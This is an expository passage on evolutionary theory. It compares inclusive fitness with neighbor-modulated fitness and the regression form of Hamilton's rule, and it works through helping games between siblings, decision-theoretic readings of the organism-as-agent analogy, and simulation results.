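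This version works for the game in which c, b and d are all 1, even though it has no term for the joint effect, d. The regression divides d between the cost and the benefit, in amounts that depend on the population.

| Cooperators in the population | Fitted cost | Fitted benefit | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 1.53 | 0.30 |

Both results are correct, but the fitted cost has fallen and the fitted benefit has risen, even though the game's payoffs are the same in both rows.

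Gardner, West and Wild used this version in 2011 to argue, in reply to Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's criticism of Hamilton's rule, that the rule requires no restrictive assumptions. Birch and Okasha argue that both sides were right, because by "cost" and "benefit" the critics meant the payoffs of a particular model and the defenders meant regression slopes. Neither side was discussing the approximate version for weak selection, which kin selection theorists use most often.

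Nowak and colleagues answered that the regression version explains nothing, because its costs and benefits depend on the whole system, including the structure of the population. A biologist has to know every individual's fitness before fitting the costs and benefits, and by then the Price equation already gives the direction of selection. Birch and Okasha agree that the rule's predictive power is limited. In some models, increasing relatedness also raises the ratio of cost to benefit, which makes cooperation less likely to evolve. A behavior may also satisfy the rule when it is rare but not when it is common. Birch and Okasha still think the rule may explain something by showing what many different models have in common.

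The claim that the fitted slopes measure causes is harder to defend. Queller himself points out that replacing the partner's genes with the phase of the moon would give an equally true rule, with a "moony relatedness" between genes and moon phase. A biologist therefore needs other evidence that a partner's genes, or the behavior they produce, affect fitness.

The guarantee also depends on using genes in the regression. Field biologists usually observe behavior, and a regression on behavior makes ε uncorrelated with behavior but not necessarily with genes. Suppose many genes promote cooperation and partners are sometimes relatives. The cooperators with the most of these genes are then the most likely to have cooperative partners and get the extra effect d. A rule with only a cost and a benefit leaves out this advantage and can be wrong.

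The regression version does not solve the problem of defining inclusive fitness either. Birch and Okasha consider using the fitted b and c to define an individual's inclusive fitness when effects are not additive. But the inclusive fitness an individual gained from an action would then depend on allele frequencies across the population, which the individual does not control.

### Choosing among true rules

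Matthijs van Veelen, a longtime critic of the regression approach, showed in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) that whether the rule can fail depends on how a biologist defines costs and benefits. The rule always holds if they are regression slopes, but it can fail if they are defined counterfactually, by comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. The last row of the table of credits uses the counterfactual definition. If d were 0.7 instead of 1, that row would give +0.13, but the true advantage of cooperating would be −0.08.

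In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, Van Veelen (2025) argues that we cannot use generality to decide which form of the rule is best. The Price equation works with any regression that includes a constant and a linear term for the individual's genes. A biologist can add squares, products and other terms, and each choice produces another rule that always gives the correct direction of selection. Hamilton's rule and Queller's rule with d are two of these rules.

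In a simulation by van Veelen, leaving a necessary term out of a regression produced a misleading coefficient, while including an unnecessary term did little harm. The population had 2,500 parents at each of eleven genetic scores from 0 to 1. In one version, expected offspring number rose with the square of the score, with no separate linear effect. A straight-line regression still gave a linear effect of 0.984, and the Price equation held exactly. In another version, the true relationship was a straight line with a slope of 1, and a regression with an unnecessary squared term gave 0.998 for the linear effect and −0.016 for the squared one.

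Van Veelen therefore recommends choosing the regression by ordinary statistical methods. One sign of a good choice is that the coefficients stay the same when the composition of the population changes. Queller's rule passes this test in the game above, because its c, b and d are each 1 whether cooperators make up 20 or 60 percent of the population. Only s changes, from 0.6 to 0.8.

The reviewers, whose reports *eLife* published with the paper, mostly agreed with this argument. One doubted that field biologists could estimate so many parameters, since they rarely measure every term even in the ordinary rule and more often test whether relatedness matters, for example by comparing species. Van Veelen replied that such comparisons may be largely unaffected, but that direct tests of the regression version are pointless because no result could contradict it. He said that all 12 direct tests in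 a 2014 review had made this mistake, and that biologists should ask which version of the rule suits which behavior in which species. Another reviewer objected that the "generalized" Price equation applies to exactly the same cases as the original. Van Veelen accepted this for the equation's basic form, but kept the name because the generalized equation allows a wider choice of regressions.

In a commentary on the paper, Allen (2025) gives an example of a longer rule. If helping has both a linear and a quadratic effect on reproductive success, the condition becomes b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ > c (*Embracing the complexity of cooperation* uses slightly different symbols). Like Hamilton's rule, this one separates effects on fitness from genetic associations, but it needs a separate coefficient of relatedness for each effect instead of a single r.

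### Does the wider domain settle the matter?

Frank thinks that neighbor-modulated fitness, which he calls direct fitness, is the more general measure. He supports this with a model in which active individuals help others and inactive ones only receive help. An active individual pays C for helping, receives B per unit of help from other active individuals, and gives B̂ to an inactive partner. Helping spreads when

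(rB − C)τ₁ + B̂τ₂ > 0

r measures how closely active partners match in behavior, whatever the reason. The two τ coefficients measure how faithfully the trait passes to future generations through the offspring of active and inactive individuals. If r is zero, dividing by τ₁ gives the usual inclusive fitness rule, with τ₂/τ₁ as relatedness. If τ₂ is zero, the condition is rB > C, which can hold even if active partners share no genes. Frank concludes that inclusive fitness is a special case and calls it "more limited and more likely to cause confusion".

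Taylor and colleagues say that the two methods "always give the same answer", but they mean under suitable conditions, mainly fair inheritance and small genetic effects. They attribute apparent differences to attempts to use the methods outside their normal range, such as between species. They thus defend the equivalence within that range but concede Frank's point about which method extends more easily beyond it.

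Birch agrees that neighbor-modulated fitness has the wider domain but rejects the conclusion that biologists should abandon inclusive fitness. He relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between a trait that spreads because of what it causes and one that spreads only because it accompanies something else that is advantageous. In the neighbor-modulated picture, costly help spreads only because it accompanies the advantage of having helpful neighbors. Birch thinks that only inclusive fitness, which counts what the help does for relatives, shows how altruism can itself be an adaptation, and he therefore considers inclusive fitness valuable wherever its assumptions hold.

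## Why does inclusive fitness, and not neighbor-modulated fitness, fit the picture of an organism as an agent?

Biologists often explain behavior as if the animal had chosen it. They may say that a bird lays five eggs because it could not feed six chicks, without supposing that the bird weighed the options. Birch compares this habit with economics, where models commonly treat people as agents who choose the feasible option that gives them the most utility. Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior contributes to survival and reproduction, often treat animals the same way, with inclusive fitness in place of utility.

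Grafen's *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999) defends the analogy between organisms and agents. Evolutionary biologists can hardly avoid words such as "selfish", "altruism" and "conflict", which seem to attribute intentions to organisms. Grafen thinks biologists avoid anthropomorphism better by tying these words to an exact statement of what the individual maximizes than by trying to eliminate them. The analogy also lets biologists treat a trait as the solution to a problem without tracking every gene that affects it.

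Grafen separates two roles that inclusive fitness plays in Hamilton's 1964 model. Its population average rises under selection, and it is the quantity that each individual should appear designed to maximize. When the success of a behavior depends on how common it is, there may be no quantity whose average consistently rises under selection, but the agent analogy can still hold. Levin and Grafen favor understanding maximization in the same way as an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). An individual does the best it can, given what everyone else is doing, if no rare mutant would do better in its place.

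A quantity can predict which genotype will spread even if no individual maximizes it. Grafen gives a non-social example in which each parent divides its effort between offspring that survive only in wet years and offspring that survive only in dry ones. Wet and dry years are equally likely, so every division gives the same expected number of survivors, but selection favors an equal split. The usual explanation is that the winning genotype has the highest geometric mean number of offspring across years. Grafen objects that this mean is a property of all the individuals who share a genotype, and such a collection "does not make decisions".

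He therefore looks for a quantity that one parent could maximize, and settles on the parent's expected share of the population's reproductive value. One offspring in a population of ten is a 10 percent share, while a thousand offspring in a population of a million are only 0.1 percent. A parent does well by this measure if it has offspring that survive in years when other parents' offspring mostly die. In equilibrium, no parent can increase its expected share this way.

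### The argument from the organism's options

A maximand is a quantity that an organism's behavior appears designed to make as large as its options allow. Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, state the idea with a symbol from Judea Pearl's work on causation. For a candidate quantity F and a behavior π, their notation becomes

F[π] = the expected value of F, given do(behavior = π)

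The word "do" means we set one organism's behavior to π and leave its social surroundings as they were. This differs from finding organisms that already behave that way, because they may also have unusual neighbors. If F is a maximand, the organism's actual behavior should tend to give a higher F than the feasible alternatives. F need not rise from one generation to the next, because the surroundings can change.

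The argument against neighbor-modulated fitness as a maximand runs as follows.

1. If organisms have a maximand, selection should not maintain a behavior that gives them less of it than another feasible behavior would.
2. An organism's options differ only in what the organism itself does, while its social surroundings stay fixed.
3. Selection can maintain costly help to relatives.
4. With its surroundings fixed, an organism that gives costly help has fewer offspring than it would have without helping.
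5. Therefore, an organism's own number of offspring, which is its neighbor-modulated fitness, is not its maximand.

Hamilton's rule supports the third premise, and the fourth follows from what "costly" means. The second premise is the one open to dispute. Someone might hold that an organism should treat its own behavior as evidence of what its relatives will do, and this would change which option looks best.

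### Stopping one helper

We can use the pairs of helpers and non-helpers from the first worked example to see how the two measures respond to an intervention. Helping leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and its partner with 3 more, relatedness is 0.5, and 20 percent of the population help. Suppose we stop one helper from helping and leave its partner's behavior unchanged.

Its own number of offspring rises by 1, from 6 to 7 if its partner helps and from 3 to 4 if its partner does not. Its inclusive fitness falls by 0.5, because it saves the cost of 1 but no longer gets credit for half of its partner's 3 extra offspring. We can also do the reverse and make a non-helper help. The averages are

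| | Neighbor-modulated fitness | Inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Helper that we stop from helping | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Non-helper | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Non-helper that we make help | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The stopped helper behaves like a non-helper but has 1.5 more offspring on average, because its partner still helps it with probability 0.6, as a helper's partner would, instead of 0.1. Inclusive fitness depends only on an individual's own behavior, so the two individuals that help have the same inclusive fitness, as do the two that don't.

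Selection favors helping because helpers average 4.8 offspring and non-helpers 4.3, but these averages come from different individuals with different partners. If a single helper stopped helping while its surroundings stayed the same, it would average 5.8 offspring instead of 4.8. Selection raises the frequency of helpers until everyone helps and has 6 offspring, even though any one of them could then have 7 by stopping.

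Fromhage and Jennions write neighbor-modulated fitness as the baseline, minus c, plus fb, where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit of being helped, and f is the probability of receiving help. If a helper stops helping, it avoids c and fb stays the same, so it has more offspring of its own however large b is. They conclude that costly help is inconsistent with organisms being adapted to maximize neighbor-modulated fitness.

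Fromhage and Jennions prefer a version of inclusive fitness that includes the help an organism receives. In this example, that version falls from 6.3 to 5.8 when the helper stops, again a drop of 0.5. When effects are additive, the organism's behavior does not change the help it receives, so including that help does not change which option is best. When effects are not additive, the choice of version affects whether inclusive fitness is a property of the individual at all.

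Some mutations resemble this intervention. Fromhage and Jennions discuss genes that affect the behavior of only a few of their carriers. If a gene is active in 1 percent of carriers, it will almost never change the behavior of two interacting relatives at once. Suppose a rare mutation like this occasionally stops a helper from helping. The affected individual gains 1 offspring and its partner loses 3. The partner carries an inactive copy of the mutation half the time, so carriers lose an average of 1.5 offspring for every 1 they gain, and selection removes the mutation. Inclusive fitness predicts this result, even though the individuals that stop helping have more offspring.

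### What an organism controls

Birch argues that an actor's inclusive fitness consists of effects the actor causes, so a biologist can imagine being the actor and ask how to behave to maximize it. That question is not useful for neighbor-modulated fitness, which includes help that the individual may have no control over. The biologist can only ask which genotypes tend to accompany good outcomes. Kramer and Meunier also regard control as the main conceptual advantage of inclusive fitness.

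Levin and Grafen call a quantity a design principle if organisms appear to adjust their traits to maximize it. They argue that neighbor-modulated fitness cannot be one because it depends on the genotypes of an individual's partners, which the individual cannot adjust. They compare neighbor-modulated fitness to being in a group of four. Selection can shape an animal's tendency to join groups, but whether the animal ends up in a group of four also depends on what other animals do.

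According to Fromhage and Jennions, Stuart West and Andy Gardner argue in their 2013 article *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* that organisms can appear designed to maximize only what they fully control. Inclusive fitness meets this condition in Hamilton's model, because an individual can change its inclusive fitness by changing its own behavior.

Levin and Grafen overstate the case when they describe neighbor-modulated fitness as outside the individual's control. The stopped helper changed its own neighbor-modulated fitness from 4.8 to 5.8. But the part an individual can change favors the wrong behavior. Fromhage and Jennions also reject the requirement of full control, if it means that nothing else may influence the outcome, because an organism that controls one of several causes of an event can still affect the event. They still agree with West and Gardner that neighbor-modulated fitness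 is not a maximand, and their reason is the intervention test.

They also offer a biological reason to care about control. An organism's genes affect one another's success through the body and behavior they jointly produce. Over many generations, selection on these genes can shape the organism's tendency to help others, but it can shape the tendency to receive help only if something about the organism influences whether others help it. For example, if begging brings more food, begging is one of the organism's options, and the intervention test can include its effects.

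### Selection for and selection of

Whether altruism can be an adaptation depends, for Birch, on the distinction that Sober drew in *The Nature of Selection* (1984).

In Sober's sense, there is selection for a property if having it "causes success in survival and reproduction", and selection of a kind of object if the process merely makes that kind more common. Suppose a gene makes rabbits both faster and paler, but only the speed helps them escape foxes. Then there is selection for speed and selection of pale rabbits. Sober thinks a trait must have been selected for to count as an adaptation, so speed qualifies and paleness does not.

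Under neighbor-modulated fitness, helping is like the pale fur. Helpers have 0.5 more offspring than non-helpers because they lose 1 by helping and gain 1.5 from having more helpful partners. Only the helpful partners contribute to their success, so there is selection of helpers but selection for having helpful partners. Under inclusive fitness, the same 1.5 is credited to the helper for the partner's extra offspring. Helping causes that gain, so there is selection for helping, and altruism can be an adaptation.

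One might object that Birch gets this result by changing what counts as success. Sober's definition refers to survival and reproduction, and helping still reduces the helper's own reproduction. If success includes relatives' offspring from the start, then of course helping relatives contributes to it.

Stopping one helper from helping provides a partial answer, because it also changes the number of copies of the allele. The helper's extra offspring carries the allele with probability 1, which is 0.8 above the population average of 0.2. The partner's three lost offspring would each have carried it with probability 0.6, which is 0.4 above average. Relative to the rest of the population, the allele therefore gains 0.8 and loses 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This means that helping causes the allele to spread, however we define success. Pale fur would fail the same test, because dyeing a rabbit darker would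 not reduce the number of copies of its genes. We still have to decide whether to count this effect as a success of the helper or only of its genes.

### A standard for small improvements

*The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) gives another reason to prefer the actor's count when explaining complex adaptations. Hamilton, like Fisher, believed that these adaptations arise through many small changes, each an improvement on what came before. Calling a change an improvement requires a standard, which should stay the same throughout the process.

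Birch imagines a behavioral strategy that evolves in stages. Selection first improves what an animal does for itself, then increases what it does for relatives, and finally reduces the fitness cost of that help. The following made-up numbers illustrate the stages, assuming a relatedness of 0.5.

| Mutation | Effect on actor's offspring | Effect on relative's offspring | Effect on actor's inclusive fitness |
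|---|---|---|---|
| Finds more food for itself | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Gives more food to a sibling | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Gives the same food at less cost | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |

Selection favors all three mutations, and all three increase the actor's inclusive fitness. The actor's own reproduction can't explain why the second is favored, and the relative's reproduction can't explain the other two. Carriers of the second mutation have more offspring on average than non-carriers, so neighbor-modulated fitness correctly predicts that it will spread. But an animal that gives food because of the mutation has fewer offspring as a result.

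Birch limits this argument to small mutations, for which additivity and actor's control approximately hold. Both approximately hold even for the alarm callers if a mutation only slightly raises the probability of calling, because two relatives will then rarely both make an additional call.

### What field biologists can measure

Levin and Grafen list five advantages of inclusive fitness for biologists who study social behavior. It predicts the direction of selection when effects are additive, provides a design principle, makes behavior easy to interpret, allows tests without genetic data, and applies to many species without a new model for each. Neighbor-modulated fitness predicts the direction of selection in more situations, but Levin and Grafen argue that such predictions are rarely important on their own and that neighbor-modulated fitness lacks the other advantages.

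If we interpret an organism as an agent maximizing its inclusive fitness, it should trade its own offspring against a relative's at the rate r, the relatedness between the two relatives. A biologist can therefore predict how much food a cub should leave for its sibling without writing down a genetic model. The same reasoning suggests studying species with unusual sex ratios, species in which individuals are more closely related to some companions than to others, and behavior that does not fit the expected rate of exchange.

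Their argument about testing depends on the fact that animals help only when they get the chance. We can adapt their model to the pair example by supposing that only one member of each pair, chosen at random, has an opportunity to help. An observer would then see the following numbers of offspring:

- animals that help: 3
- animals that receive help: 7
- animals in pairs where nobody helps: 4

The animals that help have the fewest offspring, so helping looks like a mistake. The observer can see from neighbor-modulated fitness that selection favors helping only by also counting carriers of the helping allele that had no opportunity to help. These carriers make up 60 percent of the animals that receive help, but they behave no differently from the other 40 percent, so the observer would need genetic data to tell them apart. With that data, the observer would find that carriers average 4.4 offspring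 and non-carriers 4.15.

A biologist can calculate inclusive fitness from just the observed actions and a pedigree. The cost is 4 − 3 = 1, the benefit is 7 − 4 = 3, and rb − c is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Biologists who work this way assume that the details of the trait's genetics do not matter much, an assumption Grafen has called the phenotypic gambit. Levin and Grafen say that the gambit has been remarkably successful. They add that a biologist who knew only genotypes and offspring numbers might learn that an allele was spreading but not whether it affected social behavior or resistance to disease.

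This argument depends on practical limits, so it would be weaker if biologists could easily identify the genes behind social behavior and genotype the animals. The intervention test does not depend on those limits. Levin and Grafen also advise field biologists to watch for unusual actions that relatives tend to perform on the same occasion. If the effects of these actions are also strongly non-additive, the simple inclusive fitness calculation may be wrong.

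### A useful heuristic and an unfinished proof

One example in which inclusive fitness passes the intervention test does not show that organisms generally maximize it. Hamilton's proof covered only the population's average inclusive fitness, in a model with a single gene. Birch notes that population geneticists have since found many cases in which selection does not maximize average fitness.

In his Formal Darwinism project, Grafen set out to supply the missing proof by connecting equations for changing gene frequencies with the mathematics of optimal choice. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, gives what he calls the first fully explicit argument that selection tends to produce organisms that act as if maximizing their inclusive fitness. He aimed to prove that selection always changes gene frequencies in the direction of greater inclusive fitness, and that individuals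 maximize it at an equilibrium where no feasible mutation can spread. Birch accepts the proof but objects to its unusual definition of equilibrium, which concerns whether there is any scope or potential for selection. Neither this kind of equilibrium nor the ordinary genetic kind implies the other. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, object that the quantity individuals maximize matches the usual expression for fitness or fecundity only if effects are additive. They therefore find the agent analogy formally correct but unattractive for social interactions in general.

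Birch does not think biologists need to wait for a better proof, because a heuristic that is often wrong can still be worth using if it sometimes suggests fruitful hypotheses for researchers to test. He also distinguishes the claim that organisms maximize inclusive fitness from the weaker claim that selection favors social traits because they contribute to inclusive fitness. The weaker claim is enough for altruism to be an adaptation, and it can be true of a population that never reaches an optimum.

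It is less clear how far biologists can test the stronger claim. Birch (2017) calls it an empirical conjecture that may hold in some populations some of the time, and he wants biologists to test its assumptions. Levin and Grafen treat it as a working hypothesis for generating predictions about behavior. They do not think biologists can usually test whether organisms really maximize inclusive fitness, because that would require the genetic information that the method lets them do without.

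## Could an organism still be described as maximizing neighbor-modulated fitness?

The intervention test changes one individual's behavior but not its partner's. A defender of neighbor-modulated fitness can object that this is the wrong comparison when partners are relatives. In the first worked example, a helper's partner helps with probability 0.6 and a non-helper's partner with probability 0.1, so an individual's behavior is evidence of what its partner will do. A helper can expect 4.8 offspring and a non-helper 4.3. If we compare the options this way, helping maximizes the individual's own expected number of offspring, without counting anyone else's.

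This is evidential choice, which is based on what an act indicates, whereas the intervention test uses causal choice, which is based on what an act brings about. Philosophers have developed a theory of each. According to *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, evidential decision theory bases an option's worth on its evidential connections to possible outcomes, while causal decision theory bases it on the chooser's beliefs about the option's causal connections to those outcomes.

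The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. The million is there only if the predictor expected you to take the closed box alone. Evidential theory recommends taking just the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the open box adds $1,000 either way. Similarly, helpers have more offspring on average than non-helpers, although any one of them would have one more by not helping.

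*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) discusses the taunt that evidential choosers can direct at causal ones: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene thinks the evidential choosers' riches do not vindicate their theory, because its success does not generalize beyond Newcomb problems. The taunt has more force in biology, where selection favors whichever type has more offspring on average, for whatever reason.

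### The direct-fitness method as a question about choice

Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argues that evidential decision theory, as Richard Jeffrey set it out in *The Logic of Decision*, is the correct framework for evolutionary games between correlated partners. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, works this out by comparing two averages. The first weights each outcome by how common each type of partner is in the whole population, as in Leonard Savage's decision theory. The second follows Jeffrey and weights each outcome by the chance of meeting that type of partner given one's own behavior. For the helpers and non-helpers, the averages are

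| | Helper | Non-helper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's average | 3.6 | 4.6 | −1.0 |
| Jeffrey's average | 4.8 | 4.3 | +0.5 |
| Correction for correlated partners | +1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |

The corrections differ by 1.5, which is rb, and helping spreads because this exceeds the cost of 1. Skyrms derives Hamilton's rule this way and concludes that inclusive fitness is just another way of calculating ordinary expected fitness. That conclusion assumes that the correction is what Hamilton removes and then adds back. But Hamilton's definition removes more than it adds back, so a helper's inclusive fitness is 4.5, not 4.8.

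We can read Taylor and Frank's direct-fitness method as the same kind of question. Its expression, ∂W/∂y + R ∂W/∂z, gives the change in an individual's own fitness if its trait rises by one unit and its group's average rises by R units. In the protocells, for example, a replicator at the stable competitiveness would gain by competing harder alone, but not if its relatives in the cell did the same. Its competitiveness therefore maximizes its own fitness only if we assume its neighbors change with it.

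Lehtonen and Otsuka separate the two readings with what they call the causal derivative, which measures only the change in fitness that results from a slight intervention on the trait. In their example, rainfall affects both an organism's weight and its fitness, but weight doesn't affect fitness. The causal derivative of fitness with respect to weight is therefore zero, even though the ordinary derivative is not. In the helping example, the effect of helping on the helper's own offspring is −1 by the causal derivative, and +0.5 if we include the correlation with the partner's help.

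Martens (2015), in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the direct-fitness approach is ambiguous about causes and that only inclusive fitness separates them clearly, although biologists usually regard the two approaches as different descriptions of a single causal process. Martens compares the structure of inclusive fitness to that of causal decision theory. A defender of the evidential reading can accept this, because on that reading an individual's help need not cause its partner's. The remaining question is whether an agent has to evaluate its options causally.

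### One game with two equilibria

When effects are additive, both readings recommend the same behavior. They can disagree when help is worth less between two helpers. Consider a game between full siblings, with r = 0.5, in which helping costs c = 1 and gives the partner b = 5. If both help, each also gets the extra effect d = −2.5, perhaps because they get in each other's way. An individual's extra offspring, above the baseline, are

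| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Individual helps | +1.5 | −1 |
| Individual does not help | +5 | 0 |

First suppose that there are two alleles, one whose carriers always help and one whose carriers never do. Let p be the share of helpers in the population. A helper's partner helps with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-helper's partner with probability (1 − r)p. The average numbers of extra offspring are therefore

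helpers: −c + (b + d)[r + (1 − r)p] = 0.25 + 1.25p

non-helpers: b(1 − r)p = 2.5p

The population stops changing when these are equal, which happens at

p = [c − r(b + d)] / [d(1 − r)] = 0.2

Both types then average 0.5 extra offspring. The equilibrium is stable, because helpers do better when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common.

Now ask instead when an individual could gain by changing its behavior alone. Suppose its partner helps with probability q. If the individual starts helping, its own offspring change by −c + qd and its partner's by b + qd. Weighting the partner's change by r gives a total of

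rb − c + q(1 + r)d = 1.5 − 3.75q

This is zero when q is 0.4. If every individual helps with probability p, independently of what its partner does, then q = p and nobody gains inclusively by changing alone when

p = (c − rb) / [d(1 + r)] = 0.4

At the first equilibrium, by contrast, any individual would increase its inclusive fitness by switching its behavior while everyone else's stayed the same. A helper's partner helps with probability 0.6, so the helper would gain 0.75 by stopping. A non-helper's partner helps with probability only 0.1, so the non-helper would gain 1.125 by starting to help. The alleles are in balance, but neither type behaves as an agent maximizing inclusive fitness would.

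The first kind of equilibrium comes from Grafen's 1979 paper on the hawk-dove game, a model of contests in which each animal either fights or gives way. Hamilton had suggested in 1971 that biologists could analyze games between relatives by adding r times the partner's payoff to the individual's own. Grafen showed that this can give the wrong equilibrium when each animal's genes fix its behavior, and proposed using the average number of offspring each type produces instead. He also recognized that the equilibrium changes if animals can vary how often they perform each behavior. The same year, Hines and Maynard Smith accepted his argument for non-additive games and called his measure personal fitness.

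### Which goal matches the outcome of selection?

In *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) use this game to test what organisms can appear to maximize. They imagine two rational players who share a goal and look for the Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Organisms can appear to pursue a goal if its equilibria match the states to which selection takes the population.

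Let V(i, j) be the payoff to an individual that does i when its partner does j. Okasha and Martens compare two goals:

Hamilton's 1971 sum: V(i, j) + rV(j, i)

Grafen's 1979 payoff: rV(i, i) + (1 − r)V(i, j)

A player with the first goal cares about its relative's offspring and takes its partner's behavior as given, while a player with the second cares only about its own offspring but assumes that, with probability r, its partner will do the same as it does. In the sibling game, helping a partner that does not help is worth −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 by Hamilton's sum and 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.25 by Grafen's payoff.

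Players would each help with probability 0.4 if they had Hamilton's goal and 0.2 if they had Grafen's. Okasha and Martens assume that every organism's type is hard-wired and perfectly inherited, so the proportion of helpers in their population settles at 0.2 and only Grafen's goal fits. They show that Grafen's goal also fits when d is positive, including cases where a population of helpers and a population of non-helpers are both stable.

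Both goals fit the outcome of selection when effects are additive. With the first worked example's payoffs, helping is worth 0.5 more than not helping under either goal, whatever the partner does. Okasha and Martens point out that adding any constant to all of a player's payoffs against a given partner behavior leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. Many quantities therefore fit equally well, even under Hamilton's own assumptions. This is a counterexample to the claim that only an actor-centered quantity can be a goal, at least if fitting the outcome of selection is enough to make something a goal.

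Okasha and Martens require that the goal stay the same as allele frequencies change. Otherwise we could describe any evolving population as pursuing whatever goal suited its current state. They therefore reject the costs and benefits in the regression version of Hamilton's rule, because these depend on allele frequencies. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* shows that we can rewrite any symmetric game as an additive one without changing how selection acts, but the rewritten payoffs also depend on frequencies. Okasha and Martens also assume that relatedness stays constant, and they leave open whether their result extends to local competition, several partners, different classes or more realistic inheritance.

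Lehmann, Alger and Weibull found something similar in 2015 with a model that covers many more kinds of interaction. Asexual individuals live on patches with a fixed number of places, and some of their offspring migrate. As Levin and Grafen describe the model, one candidate goal is the individual's own number of offspring plus its neighbors' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Another is the individual's own number of offspring, averaged over imagined patches where various numbers of neighbors share its strategy, with weights that reflect how often a mutant would meet other mutants. Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, summarize the 2015 result as showing that individuals appear to maximize a weighted average of individual fitness, which is distinct from inclusive fitness.

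Levin and Grafen reply that these successful goals are neighbor-modulated fitness under other names. They say that Grafen's 1979 payoff is an individual's expected number of offspring in a two-player game, which is why it predicts which allele spreads. A defender of neighbor-modulated fitness could accept this reply and conclude that organisms do, in a sense, appear to maximize it. Levin and Grafen resist that conclusion because an organism cannot adjust its partners' genotypes.

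They also deny that Okasha and Martens tested inclusive fitness at all, because Hamilton's 1971 sum includes the partner's whole payoff and not just the part that the actor causes. Levin and Grafen propose

V(i, j) + r[V(j, i) − V(j, j)]

where j is the usual behavior in the population. The bracket contains only the difference that the actor makes by doing i instead of j. This is closer to Hamilton's definition, but it does not explain the disagreement about the equilibrium. The term they subtract, rV(j, j), is the same whatever the actor does, so it cannot change which option is best. Their formula also gives 0.4. They recover inclusive fitness maximization through a different assumption, that organisms can evolve to mix their behaviors with any probability.

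With that assumption, neighbor-modulated fitness gives 0.4 as well. Let y be the individual's probability of helping and z its sibling's. Its extra offspring are then −y + 5z − 2.5yz, and the direct-fitness expression at y = z = p is

(−1 − 2.5p) + 0.5(5 − 2.5p) = 1.5 − 3.75p

which is zero at p = 0.4. The choice between 0.2 and 0.4 therefore does not depend on whether we credit offspring to actors or recipients. It depends on which mutations can occur.

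### The mirror effect

Fromhage and Jennions use the term "mirror effect" for a gene's tendency to be active at the same time in interacting relatives that carry it. They measure it as the probability that the gene is active in the partner, given that the partner carries it and that it is active in the individual. An allele that always makes its carriers help has the strongest possible mirror effect.

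A gene can avoid the mirror effect in two ways. It may be active in only a small fraction of its carriers, so two relatives rarely express it together. Its expression may also depend on a difference between the partners, such as size or age. For example, a gene for helping a younger sibling is never active in both members of a pair.

Fromhage and Jennions illustrate the consequences with a more extreme game, in which b = 10, c = 1 and d = −10. Two helpers interfere with each other so badly that neither benefits. An allele that always causes helping cannot spread, because all the benefits go to siblings that lack it. Yet a lone helper gains 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 in inclusive fitness. Helping fails to evolve despite this potential gain only because the model contains no gene that can make one sibling help without the other. A gene for helping only when older than one's sibling would spread at once.

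The same happens in the milder game with b = 5 and d = −2.5. When 20 percent of individuals always help and the rest never do, helpers and non-helpers both average 0.5 extra offspring. A rare mutant that helps with probability 0.4 averages 0.8, because it and a sibling with the same mutation are less likely to both help. Fromhage and Jennions prove that any gene that causes helping with a probability between 0 and 1 can invade this equilibrium.

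Mutants that always or never help cannot invade in the other direction. In a population where everyone helps with probability 0.4, the average is 1.2 extra offspring. A rare mutant that always helps averages 0.75, and one that never helps averages 1.0. If siblings can use their ages to divide the roles, they do better still:

| What the genes can do | Share of individuals that help | Average extra offspring |
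|---|---|---|
| Always help or never help | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Help with some probability | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Help only if older | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Individuals maximize their inclusive fitness, given what others do, in the second and third rows but not in the first.

An example from Skyrms shows that whether a mixed outcome is a mistake can depend on what genes are assumed to control. Two clones play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and its partner gets 7. Since clones have r = 1, Hamilton's 1971 sum adds the partner's whole payoff, and its equilibrium is a mixture in which two thirds cooperate. Skyrms calls a mixed outcome surely wrong, because clones always meet their own type, so cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2. This is correct if a gene fixes each clone's act. But if a gene makes each clone cooperate with probability two thirds,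 independently of the other, the average payoff is 3.33, which is higher than the 3 from universal cooperation.

### Simulations with different kinds of mutation

Fromhage and Jennions tested their argument with computer simulations of the milder sibling game. Each population had 1,000 individuals with one copy of each gene, and half of the individuals helped at the start. In each of 1,000 time steps, the individuals formed pairs, each pair produced four offspring, and the offspring played the game with a sibling. The program then drew the next generation at random, giving individuals with higher payoffs a better chance. Each gene mutated with probability 0.001. The results are averages over 100 runs.

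In one set of runs, a single gene controlled helping. For the first 400 steps, it had only two alleles, one for always helping and one for never helping, and the share of helpers settled near 0.2. After that, mutations could produce any probability of helping from 0 to 1, and the share of helpers quickly rose to about 0.4. These mutations could have large effects, so the result did not depend on behavior changing in small steps.

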